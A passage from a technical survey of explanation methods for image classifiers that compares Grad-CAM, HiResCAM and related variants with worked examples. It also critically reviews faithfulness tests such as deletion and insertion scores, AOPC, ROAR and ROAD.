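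### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM gets its weights from gradients, so it works on the original network. The procedure in the *Grad-CAM* paper has five steps:

1. Choose a class and a convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Compute the derivative of the class's logit with respect to every cell of every feature map in that layer.
3. Average the derivatives over each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
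4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results, and set negative values to zero (the ReLU).
5. Stretch the map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

If the network already ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the derivative of the logit with respect to each cell of feature map $k$ is $w^c_k/Z$. Grad-CAM averages these equal derivatives, so its weight for the map is also $w^c_k/Z$. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM is therefore CAM divided by $Z$, and the constant disappears when software rescales the map for display.

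The ReLU can still make the two pictures differ. Suppose a CAM has the values 6, 2, −2 and −2. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Applying the ReLU before rescaling gives 1, 0.33, 0 and 0, so the second cell looks weaker.

As evidence that the maps are useful, the *Grad-CAM* paper describes a network trained to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but got only 82% right on a more balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hair, and 78% of the doctors in the search results turned out to be men and 93% of the nurses women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, it got 90% right. The maps led to a fix that worked, although balancing the data might have helped whatever the maps showed.

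The paper also tests faithfulness by comparing Grad-CAM with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method. Even 0.254 is weak agreement, and the occlusion maps depend on the size and colour of the patch used to cover parts of the image.

### What averaging can do

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to step 3. A feature can count for a class in one part of the image and against it in another, and an average over the whole feature map erases the difference. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own derivative and then adds up the feature maps:

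$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

Two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells are enough to show the problem. Let $G^1$ and $G^2$ hold the derivatives of the logit with respect to $A^1$ and $A^2$:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad G^1=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad G^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

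The average derivative is 0.5 for the first feature map and 1 for the second. Grad-CAM therefore gives the top left cell 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the bottom right cell 1 × 2 = 2, marking both equally. HiResCAM gives the same cells −4 and 2, so only the bottom right cell remains marked after a ReLU.

If these derivatives are the weights of a final linear layer with no bias, the logit is −4 + 2 = −2. Erasing the top left feature raises the logit to 2, and erasing the bottom right feature lowers it to −4. Grad-CAM therefore gives the top left feature, which is evidence against the class, the same value as the bottom right feature, which is evidence in favour.

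The network did use the top left cell here. If the −1 is changed to 0, the cell has no effect on the logit, but the average derivative of the first map rises to 0.75. Grad-CAM then gives the unused cell a value of 3, more than the 2 it gives the bottom right cell.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM can't make this mistake when applied to the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in a single fully connected layer. The logit is then a weighted sum of all the cells plus a constant. The derivatives are the weights, so each HiResCAM value is exactly what its cell added to the sum. With global average pooling, every cell of a feature map has the same derivative, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree after rescaling. According to Draelos and Carin, ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end this way. A study that compares Grad-CAM with HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer of a standard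 ResNet is therefore comparing maps that differ only in scale.

The proof doesn't cover networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, the network used in the doctor and nurse experiment. It also applies to cells rather than individual pixels. Each cell depends on a large part of the image, so a bright spot on the overlay doesn't prove that the network used the pixels directly beneath it.

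Draelos and Carin compared the methods on the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that they built without the pooling step. They report the distance between each map and the locations the model used. They define those locations by HiResCAM, so its distance is always 0 and the figures for Grad-CAM are distances between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. On the ResNet, these range from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. They show that the methods disagree on real photographs, but the argument for HiResCAM depends on the proof.

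Mean overlap with the objects' outlines was slightly higher for Grad-CAM's maps than for HiResCAM's, at 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps and judged Grad-CAM's to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM's highlight as the bigger one in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's in 14%. Draelos and Carin suspect that Grad-CAM tends to spread the highlight beyond what the model used, in which case averaging makes the maps more plausible but less faithful.

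### One name, several weightings

Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022), in *RSI-Grad-CAM*, describe an optional step in Grad-CAM that sets negative derivatives to zero before averaging. The *Grad-CAM* paper tries two other changes, taking absolute values of the derivatives and using their maximum instead of their average. Layer-CAM has its own name and is close to HiResCAM. It multiplies each cell by its own derivative but first sets negative derivatives to zero. These rules give different results in the 2 by 2 example:

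| Method | Top left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM, positive derivatives only | 3 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM, absolute derivatives | 4 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM, maximum derivative | 4 | 2 |
| HiResCAM before ReLU | −4 | 2 |
| HiResCAM after ReLU | 0 | 2 |
| Layer-CAM | 0 | 2 |

A paper could call any of the first four maps "Grad-CAM". The optional step makes the top left corner look like the most important place in the image, although the feature there lowers the score.

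Other variants compute the weights differently. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted average based on higher derivatives, to handle images with several instances of the same object. Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask on the photograph and takes the network's score for the masked image as the weight. Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time and bases its weight on how far the score falls. All three still give each feature map a single weight, so they can't treat a feature as evidence for the class in one place and against it in another. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

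Two further variants borrow from Integrated Gradients. Integrated Grad-CAM averages the maps computed for a series of images between a baseline and the photograph. Lucas and colleagues' RSI-Grad-CAM accumulates the derivatives along such a series and uses the totals to weight the feature maps. Unlike plain Grad-CAM, both therefore need a baseline.

Conversely, one computation sometimes has several names. Draelos and Carin point out that HiResCAM at the input layer is gradient times input. Rao, Böhle and Schiele note in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) that gradient times input at the final layer had already appeared as "DetGrad-CAM". That product, summed over the feature maps, is also HiResCAM.

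### What "we used Grad-CAM" leaves open

A paper that reports only "we used Grad-CAM" omits the layer, the target score, the class explained, whether a ReLU was applied, how the map was resized and normalized, the colour scale, and the library version. Some of these details affect only how the map looks, but others change which regions it highlights.

The choice of layer has a large effect on the map. In the *Grad-CAM* paper, maps from AlexNet and VGG-16 locate the object less accurately the earlier the layer. "The last convolutional layer" is ambiguous, since VGG-16's final feature maps are 14 by 14 cells before the last pooling step and 7 by 7 after it. Zhou and colleagues removed GoogLeNet's last layers to get maps of 14 by 14 instead of 7 by 7. The localization error (the share of images with a wrong label or a badly placed box) fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, even though the altered network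 classified images less accurately.

The target score in the original method is the logit. Lucas and colleagues warn that with a probability the gradient almost disappears when the network is confident. At a probability of 0.9999, the derivative of the probability with respect to the class's own logit is about 0.0001. Rescaling the map can hide this, but a probability also depends on the other logits. In a network with two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability is

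$$\nabla p_1 = p_1(1-p_1)\,(\nabla S_1 - \nabla S_2)$$

Suppose the second class's logit also has a derivative of 1 everywhere on $A^2$ and 0 on $A^1$. The derivatives on $A^2$ then cancel in the gradient of the probability, so Grad-CAM for the probability marks only the top left corner. Grad-CAM for the logit still marks both corners.

Authors also need to say whether they explained the predicted class or the true one. In one *Grad-CAM* test, researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the map for "boxer" still marked the dog. *Grad-CAM* presents this as robustness, but it also means that a well-placed map for the true class does not show that the network recognized the object.

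Removing the ReLU raised the localization error on ImageNet from 59.65% to 74.98% in the same paper. The paper's main figure for the same method and network is 56.51%, and the stated difference is that the main test used ten crops of each image and the ReLU test used one. The main figure is 0.7 points better than CAM's 57.20%. However, CAM ran on a retrained network with worse classification, and the two papers drew their boxes at different thresholds, 15% and 20% of the map's maximum, so the gap is weak evidence of which method makes the better map.

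Stretching a map spreads colour across cell borders, and how much it spreads depends on the interpolation. The colour scale determines how prominent the middle values look. Normalization and library defaults matter for the same reasons as with occlusion and gradient maps.

### The same methods at the same layer

Comparisons usually evaluate each method at its customary layer. Integrated Gradients is usually evaluated at the input, so its map has to account for the whole network, while Grad-CAM's map accounts only for the part after the last convolutional layer. Rao and colleagues asked how much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage comes from this easier task.

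They built 500 grids of 2 by 2 photographs from ImageNet, each photograph of a different class and classified with a confidence of at least 0.99 on its own. For each class in a grid, they measured the share of positive attribution inside the photograph of that class. If the positive values add up to 40 and 30 of that lies in the right photograph, the score is 0.75. An even spread scores 0.25, which serves as the chance level. With four classes per grid, this gave 2,000 maps per method. They ran twelve methods on seven convolutional networks and tested every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

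At the input, most backpropagation-based methods did poorly. Positive values in their maps were almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM's median score at the input was also poor, falling below chance. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM. Rao and colleagues report the results as box plots, so the effect is hard to express as a percentage, but they conclude that the differences between some methods essentially vanish when the methods are compared at the same layer.

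Part of this result follows from the algebra. Five of the seven networks have global average pooling right after the last convolutional layer. On those five, Grad-CAM and gradient times input at that layer are the same computation, as is Integrated Gradients if its baseline is zero. The methods also matched on the two VGG networks, which is more informative because the algebra doesn't guarantee a match there.

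The plain gradient and guided backpropagation still performed poorly at the last layer, and RISE, which averages over random masks, was poor or inconsistent throughout. Layer-wise relevance propagation did well at every layer, but only with some settings. Rao and colleagues varied $\gamma$, which sets how much extra weight positive contributions get. The method did poorly with values up to 0.01, especially at the input, and well with 0.25, a common choice.

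A low score in this test doesn't prove that a map is wrong. If a grid contains two breeds of dog, the network may use features of one as evidence for the other. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second test, DiFull, in which each photograph goes through the network separately and has its own final classifier, so the other three can't affect its score. They also put the same class in two opposite corners.

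Most of the backpropagation methods scored almost perfectly, because the gradient in the disconnected photographs is zero. Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could have influenced the score, because it averages the derivatives over each feature map. If a feature map has the value 4 in both corners and the derivative is 1 in the first corner and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.25 and both corners get a value of 1. Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM failed in the same way, but Layer-CAM, which doesn't average, did not. This test supports Draelos and Carin's objection without using HiResCAM as the reference.

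DiFull can't check whether a map marks the right places within a photograph, so Rao and colleagues call it a necessary but not sufficient condition. Passing it may also depend on how the network is written. When they rewrote a network without changing its outputs, one version of relevance propagation moved nearly all its relevance to the disconnected photographs.

They also sorted each method's maps by score and averaged them in groups, from the best 2% to the worst 2%, to avoid relying on hand-picked examples. Every method had some poor maps. Many of the poor maps on the ordinary grids marked features in a neighbouring photograph that the network might have used.

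### Blurring the map

Noise accounted for the rest of the difference. Rao and colleagues blurred the maps that Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had produced at the input layer, replacing each pixel's value with a weighted average of its surroundings. On VGG19, with the largest blur (257 pixels on an image 448 pixels wide), Integrated Gradients scored higher on the ordinary grids than Grad-CAM did at the last layer.

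A small example shows how a blur can do this. Suppose four pixels in the right photograph have attributions of 3, −2, 3 and −2, and four elsewhere have 2, −3, 2 and −3. The positive values sum to 6 in the right photograph and 4 elsewhere, so the score is 0.6. Averaging within each group gives 0.5 and −0.5, which raises the score to 1. The original map already contained this information, but the score didn't reflect it because negative values are left out of the calculation.

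Blurring also made Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM more similar in which images they scored well on. With a blur of 129 pixels, the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19 and from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet152, with Integrated Gradients applied at the input and Grad-CAM at the last layer. The supplement's text gives 0.34 and 0.80 for what seems to be the same VGG19 comparison. These figures compare scores across images, so they don't show that the maps matched pixel by pixel.

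Blurring helped gradient times input on VGG19 but hardly at all on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalization, a step in ResNets that centres the numbers entering a layer around zero and so makes their signs less meaningful. They tested a version of VGG19 with batch normalization and the benefit disappeared, which is good evidence for their explanation.

"Smoothing" can also refer to SmoothGrad, which adds noise to the image and averages the gradients. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, find that more noise makes SmoothGrad maps more stable when the training data change, but moves them further from the original gradient map. They call this a loss of fidelity, meaning fidelity to the unsmoothed map, not to the model. Their result doesn't directly apply to blurring the finished map, and a paper that reports "Gaussian smoothing" should specify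 which of the two it used.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

All of these findings about classifiers concern convolutional networks and may not carry over to vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier. Draelos and Carin's proof assumes a convolutional network, and Rao and colleagues leave vision transformers to future work.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, so a user has to arrange these lists back into a grid before applying Grad-CAM. Many vision transformers also classify from one extra list that doesn't belong to any patch. In those models, the patches' outputs from the last block have no effect on the logits, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM gives a blank map there. The user has to pick an earlier layer and can't default to "the last layer", which at least narrows the choice in a convolutional network.

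## Deletion, insertion and retraining scores

Most tests of faithfulness start from the idea that if an explanation map marks what a classifier used, destroying the marked pixels should lower the class score quickly. These tests need no human annotation, because they measure only how the classifier's output changes, and applied papers now cite them as a check on Grad-CAM pictures. For example, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) uses them to support the claim that a small convolutional network responds to the signing hand and not to the room behind it.

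### One procedure under several names

The tester ranks the pixels from the highest value in the map to the lowest, replaces the first few with something uninformative, runs the classifier on the altered image and records the target score. The tester then replaces the next few as well, and continues down the list. If the map ranks the important pixels first, the score falls steeply. Researchers choose the other details of the procedure differently and have given the variants different names.

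The oldest name is pixel flipping. Bach and colleagues, who introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, used binary images and switched each pixel to its opposite state. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs under the name region perturbation. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the square that the map ranked highest. If $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ replacements and $f$ the class score, their summary of the curve is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

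$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

This is the average fall in the score over $L$ steps, averaged again over all the images. Higher values are better. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared mainly about the order of the most relevant regions.

Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections and repeated the random replacement ten times. Relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three, ahead of gradient magnitudes and deconvolution, the method Zeiler and Fergus used to project activations back to pixels. On one collection of scenes, the gradient maps did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues point out that gradients address a slightly different problem, since the test replaces whole regions with arbitrary values.

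This order of removal is called "most relevant first" (MoRF). In the reverse order, "least relevant first" (LeRF), a good map keeps the score high for as long as possible.

The most widely used names, deletion and insertion, come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. The paper also introduces an explanation method called RISE, which works by covering random parts of the image. It draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells, switches each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to cover the image and shifts it by a random distance. It then multiplies the image by this mask, which darkens the parts that are off, and records the class probability. After $N$ masks, the value of pixel $\lambda$ is

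$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where $M_i(\lambda)$ says how visible the pixel was under mask $i$, from 0 to 1, $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel gets a high value if the class probability tends to be high when the pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network, VGG16, and 8,000 for another, ResNet50.

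Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion score is the area under the class probability curve as pixels are removed in most-relevant-first (MoRF) order, so lower is better. Their insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the photograph, restores the pixels in the same order and measures the area under the rising curve, so higher is better. For deletion, they set pixels to zero instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained. They explain that they blur the starting image for insertion because an oval group of pixels restored on a plain canvas might be classified as a balloon, and a blurred canvas produces fewer such sharp edges. They add that the blurred start gives higher insertion scores for all methods.

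| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE came first in every column of these ImageNet results. It may have had an advantage because it builds its maps from the network's responses to partly blackened images, and the deletion test uses similar images.

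Insertion and LeRF are the same test if the canvas used for insertion matches the replacement value used for LeRF. Restoring the most important 25% of pixels to the canvas then produces the same image as removing the least important 75% from the original, so the insertion curve is the LeRF curve read from right to left, and the areas under the two curves are equal. If insertion starts from a blurred canvas and LeRF replaces pixels with grey, the two tests measure different things.

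A related score, average drop, uses a single altered image instead of a sequence. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, give it as

$$\mathrm{drop}=\max\big(0,\; f(x)-f(x\odot h)\big)$$

where $h$ is the explanation map. Multiplying by the map hides the pixels with low values, so a small drop is good. A companion score, increase in confidence, is the share of images whose score goes up after the multiplication. Some papers divide the drop by the original score, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 could appear as 0.3 or as 33%. Average drop also depends on the map's values and not only on their order, which makes post-processing part of the measurement. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the photograph untouched and gets a perfect drop of zero, although it explains nothing.

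### What one curve can give

Suppose the class score is 0.9 for the original image and 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels have gone. If straight lines join the points, the deletion area is the average height of each segment times its width:

$$0.25\times(0.7+0.4+0.25+0.15)=0.375$$

AOPC is the average drop from the starting score. The drops here are 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so AOPC is 0.5. If the test stops at half the image, only the first three drops count and AOPC is 0.33.

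*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026), which trains a network to produce explanation maps, gives another version of the deletion score. Its formula averages the scores after each removal and leaves out the original image.

| Calculation | Points used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion area, straight lines between points | all five | 0.375 |
| Deletion as the mean after each removal | last four | 0.275 |
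| AOPC to the end | all five | 0.50 |
| AOPC stopped at half | first three | 0.33 |

The gap between the two deletion scores shrinks as the steps get finer. For a curve that also runs from 0.9 to 0.1, the gap would be 0.02 with steps of 5% instead of 25%. That is still larger than the gap between Grad-CAM and LIME on ResNet50 in the *RISE* results, so using a score copied from another paper can change a method's rank in a table.

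Within one study, this choice of formula doesn't affect the order of the methods on a given image if every curve runs to the end. All the curves start with the same photograph and end with the same blank image, so only the points between them matter, and all three full-length formulas treat those points alike. The stopping point does affect the order. A second map with the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.1 has a full AOPC of 0.51, slightly better than the first map's 0.50. If both curves stop halfway, the second map scores 0.32, slightly worse than the first map's 0.33.

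The size of each step can also depend on the map. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) reports an AOPC in which each step erases the pixels within an interval of 0.1 in the map's values, instead of a fixed number of pixels. If half of one map's pixels are above 0.9 and only 1% of another's are, the first step erases half the image for the first map and 1% for the second. The first map can get a higher AOPC just because it marks more pixels. The paper reports 0.907 for its own method and less than 0.6 for the others, but these figures aren't comparable with AOPC as Samek and colleagues define it.

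Grad-CAM's final ReLU can leave a large part of the map tied at zero. The map then doesn't determine the order in which to remove those pixels, so the tail of the curve depends on how the software breaks ties.

Scores from different classifiers are also hard to compare. Petsiuk and colleagues write that the values are better for ResNet50 because it is the better classifier. That fits the insertion scores, but all four deletion scores are better on VGG16, possibly because a less confident network starts from a lower score. Halving every score in the worked example would reduce the deletion area from 0.375 to 0.1875, which counts as better, without any change in the map. It would also reduce the insertion area, which counts as worse.

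Scores also vary with the dataset. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports insertion scores for RISE of 0.978 on handwritten digits, 0.61 on the small photographs of CIFAR and 0.50 on ImageNet. The corresponding deletion scores are 0.120, 0.124 and 0.044. For ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues' own figures on ResNet50 are 0.727 for insertion and 0.108 for deletion. The gap could come from the network, the starting canvas or the step size, and the method's name, the dataset and the two scores are not enough to tell which.

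### Images the network has never seen

The main objection to all these scores is that a photograph with holes in it is no longer the kind of image the network learned from. The class score may fall because the missing pixels mattered, or only because the alteration itself disrupted the network's prediction. In Klotz and colleagues' experiment, for example, the black rectangle itself raised the score for farmland.

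Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images altered in the same way, and these got 63.53% right. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most of the images, and the first network failed largely because it had never seen such images.

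They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative about the answer. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. In a perfect test, accuracy would not fall until those 12, or 75% of the features, had been removed. Without retraining, accuracy fell earlier, so a completely wrong ranking looked informative.

Confusion can affect a ranking of methods because their maps produce holes of different shapes, which may not lower every curve by the same amount. A speckled gradient map removes single pixels and disturbs texture across the whole photograph, while a Grad-CAM map removes one compact area and leaves the rest intact. Speckle could therefore help a map in the deletion test and hurt it in the insertion test. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found such a pattern when it varied the coarseness of its own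 method's maps on 1,000 ImageNet images: finer maps did better on deletion and coarser ones on insertion. It favors deletion because the first steps stay close to the real photograph, while insertion begins with an arbitrary canvas, in this case a black one. This argument is reasonable for the first few steps, but by the end of the deletion curve the image is just as artificial.

Nieradzik and colleagues try to avoid large changes to the image by using an adversarial attack, which alters every pixel very slightly in the direction that most damages the classification. Their test removes these alterations in the order given by the map and measures how the class score recovers. Every image in the sequence looks almost like the original, so the objection about holes is much weaker. In their comparison of 16 methods across 15 combinations of dataset and network, SmoothGrad performed best.

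That ranking needs caution because the attack uses the gradient. It changes every pixel by the same small amount, using the gradient only to choose the direction. To a first approximation, undoing the change at one pixel restores the score in proportion to the size of the gradient there. A map of gradient magnitudes therefore ranks pixels in close to the ideal order for this test, and SmoothGrad is an averaged gradient. The test may measure sensitivity to small changes well, but that doesn't make it a fair test of attributions, which measure something different.

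Schinagl and colleagues train an explainer network to improve the deletion and insertion scores directly, which they make possible by replacing the sorting step with a smooth approximation. To keep the explainer from exploiting artefacts of individual pixels, they rank regions during training and keep changing the size of the grid. This precaution suggests that an explainer can find removal orders that score well for the wrong reasons. Because the explainer is trained on these scores, good results show that the training worked, but evidence that its maps are faithful has to come from another test.

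### ROAR: retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' reply to the objection is to let a network get used to the holes. They call it ROAR, for "remove and retrain", and it works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute an explanation map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
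3. Train a new network, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels carried information that the new network couldn't get from the rest of the image, and the map scores well. The replacement value should no longer distort the network's predictions, since it appears throughout the training images.

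They applied this to ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes), with 18 ways of making a map. They also ran a reverse test that keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the others, but this hardly separated the methods. Together the two tests needed 540 altered datasets and, with five networks trained on each, 2,700 training runs.

The comparison included a random order and a Sobel filter, which finds edges in an image. Neither uses the classifier, so any method that reveals something about the classifier ought to beat both. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random order on every dataset and at every level of removal. They also did no better than the edge filter. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of each image, was also below random, and for gradients and Integrated Gradients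 it did worse than a single map. But two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean.

This result may depend partly on the sign of the gradient. Hooker and colleagues' formula for the gradient map keeps the sign, so pixels with large negative gradients rank at the bottom. Simonyan and colleagues' saliency map uses the absolute value, so those pixels would rank near the top. Squaring gives the same ranking as taking the absolute value, and Hooker and colleagues report that the squared versions of all three basic methods slightly beat the random order. The often-repeated finding that gradient maps are worse than random therefore applies to signed maps, while the same paper supports the conclusion that unsigned maps are barely better than random.

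A deeper problem is that ROAR evaluates one network's maps by training other networks. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Those features can differ from the ones the original network uses, as with the horse classifier that depended on a photographer's watermark. A faithful map would mark the watermark, and ROAR would remove it from every picture. The new network would then learn to recognize the horse, its accuracy would hardly fall, and the faithful map would get a poor score.

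The same can happen whenever an image contains the same information twice, as photographs nearly always do. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a network can often infer a missing pixel from those around it. Removing scattered pixels leaves these neighbours in place, while removing the pixels highlighted by a smooth map takes out the neighbours too. This would give smooth maps an advantage, and some direct evidence suggests they have one. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM and another smooth method did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own, more detailed maps. Smoothing the paper's maps eliminated the difference. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry maps.

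The computation needed for retraining limits where people can use ROAR. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three repeats, which takes 120 training runs. It used CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have required too much computation. *Fine-Grained* did the same, and found that accuracy fell only after 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients. Both papers' ROAR results come from images of 32 by 32 pixels, where the "top 10%" is about 100 pixels.

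### ROAD: hiding the shape of the holes

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the masked areas in retraining tests can themselves reveal the class. In their example, a network has to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good map marks the object, and the test covers it with grey. The retrained network can then use the position of the grey area to answer correctly every time. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the good map gets a bad score.

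A network trained on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which record the position of each removed pixel but not its colour, reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of Integrated Gradients. A network that saw the full images reached 85%. The shape of the area a map marks apparently contains a good deal of information about what is in the picture.

Rong and colleagues describe the effect with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing tells about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling the holes. Then

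$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the mask. The third is the class information the mask would add to what the filled image already provides. If the holes are plainly visible, the mask adds nothing, so the third term is zero and all the class information in the mask's shape counts in the result. Rong and colleagues checked this visibility and found that a small network could tell filled pixels from original ones almost without error when the fill was a fixed colour.

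This leakage also makes the comparison with a random order harder to interpret. A mask from an explanation method can help the retrained network, but a random mask can't because it has no connection with the class. Some methods may have done worse than random in ROAR because their masks had recognizable shapes or because their maps were poor, and it isn't possible to tell which from Hooker and colleagues' results.

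Rong and colleagues address this with noisy linear imputation, which fills in missing pixels in a way that is hard to detect. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours all have the value 120 and the diagonal ones 60, the pixel becomes 80 + 20 = 100. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the averages depend on one another, so all the equations have to be solved together. They then add a little random noise so that a network can't recognize the filled pixels as exact averages of their neighbours.

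They tested the new fill on eight explanation methods, and first checked whether the methods rank the same when the most relevant pixels are removed first as when the least relevant are. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. With a fixed colour, the correlation was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. With the new fill, it was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. One version of SmoothGrad, applied to Integrated Gradients, was the worst of its group of four in one removal order and the best in the other when the fill was a fixed colour. With the new fill, it was the best in both.

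The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary. With a fixed colour, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.15 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.09 when the least relevant were removed first. With the new fill, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.94. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining step and named the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33.3 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR with its usual fixed colour. The paper gives this as 0.9% of ROAR's time in its table, which matches those figures, but as 0.7% in its text, which matches retraining with the new fill (4,686 seconds).

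These results make a good case for no longer filling removed pixels with a fixed colour and for skipping the retraining. They are weaker evidence that ROAD ranks the methods correctly, because two tests that agree can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* reports the same preference for blurry maps in ROAD as in ROAR. Most of the figures above come from CIFAR-10, although Rong and colleagues say that their experiments on Food-101 support them. On a large photograph, filling a wide hole by averaging leaves a smooth patch that a network or a person could probably still notice.

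### Four ways to remove part of a breast scan

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (September 2026) compared replacement values on a medical task. They tested seven explanation methods on 116 breast MRI scans, using a vision transformer that classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The classifier was only moderately accurate, at 57%.

A transformer can compute its answer without chosen patches of an image, which a convolutional network can't do. The patches exchange information through attention, and attention masking switches off this exchange for the chosen ones, so they don't need to be filled with a colour. Poolpol and colleagues compared attention masking with three fills: "black", "white" and the lowest brightness in the scan. Their black and white were ten standard deviations below and above the average brightness, outside the range of any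 real scan in the test set.

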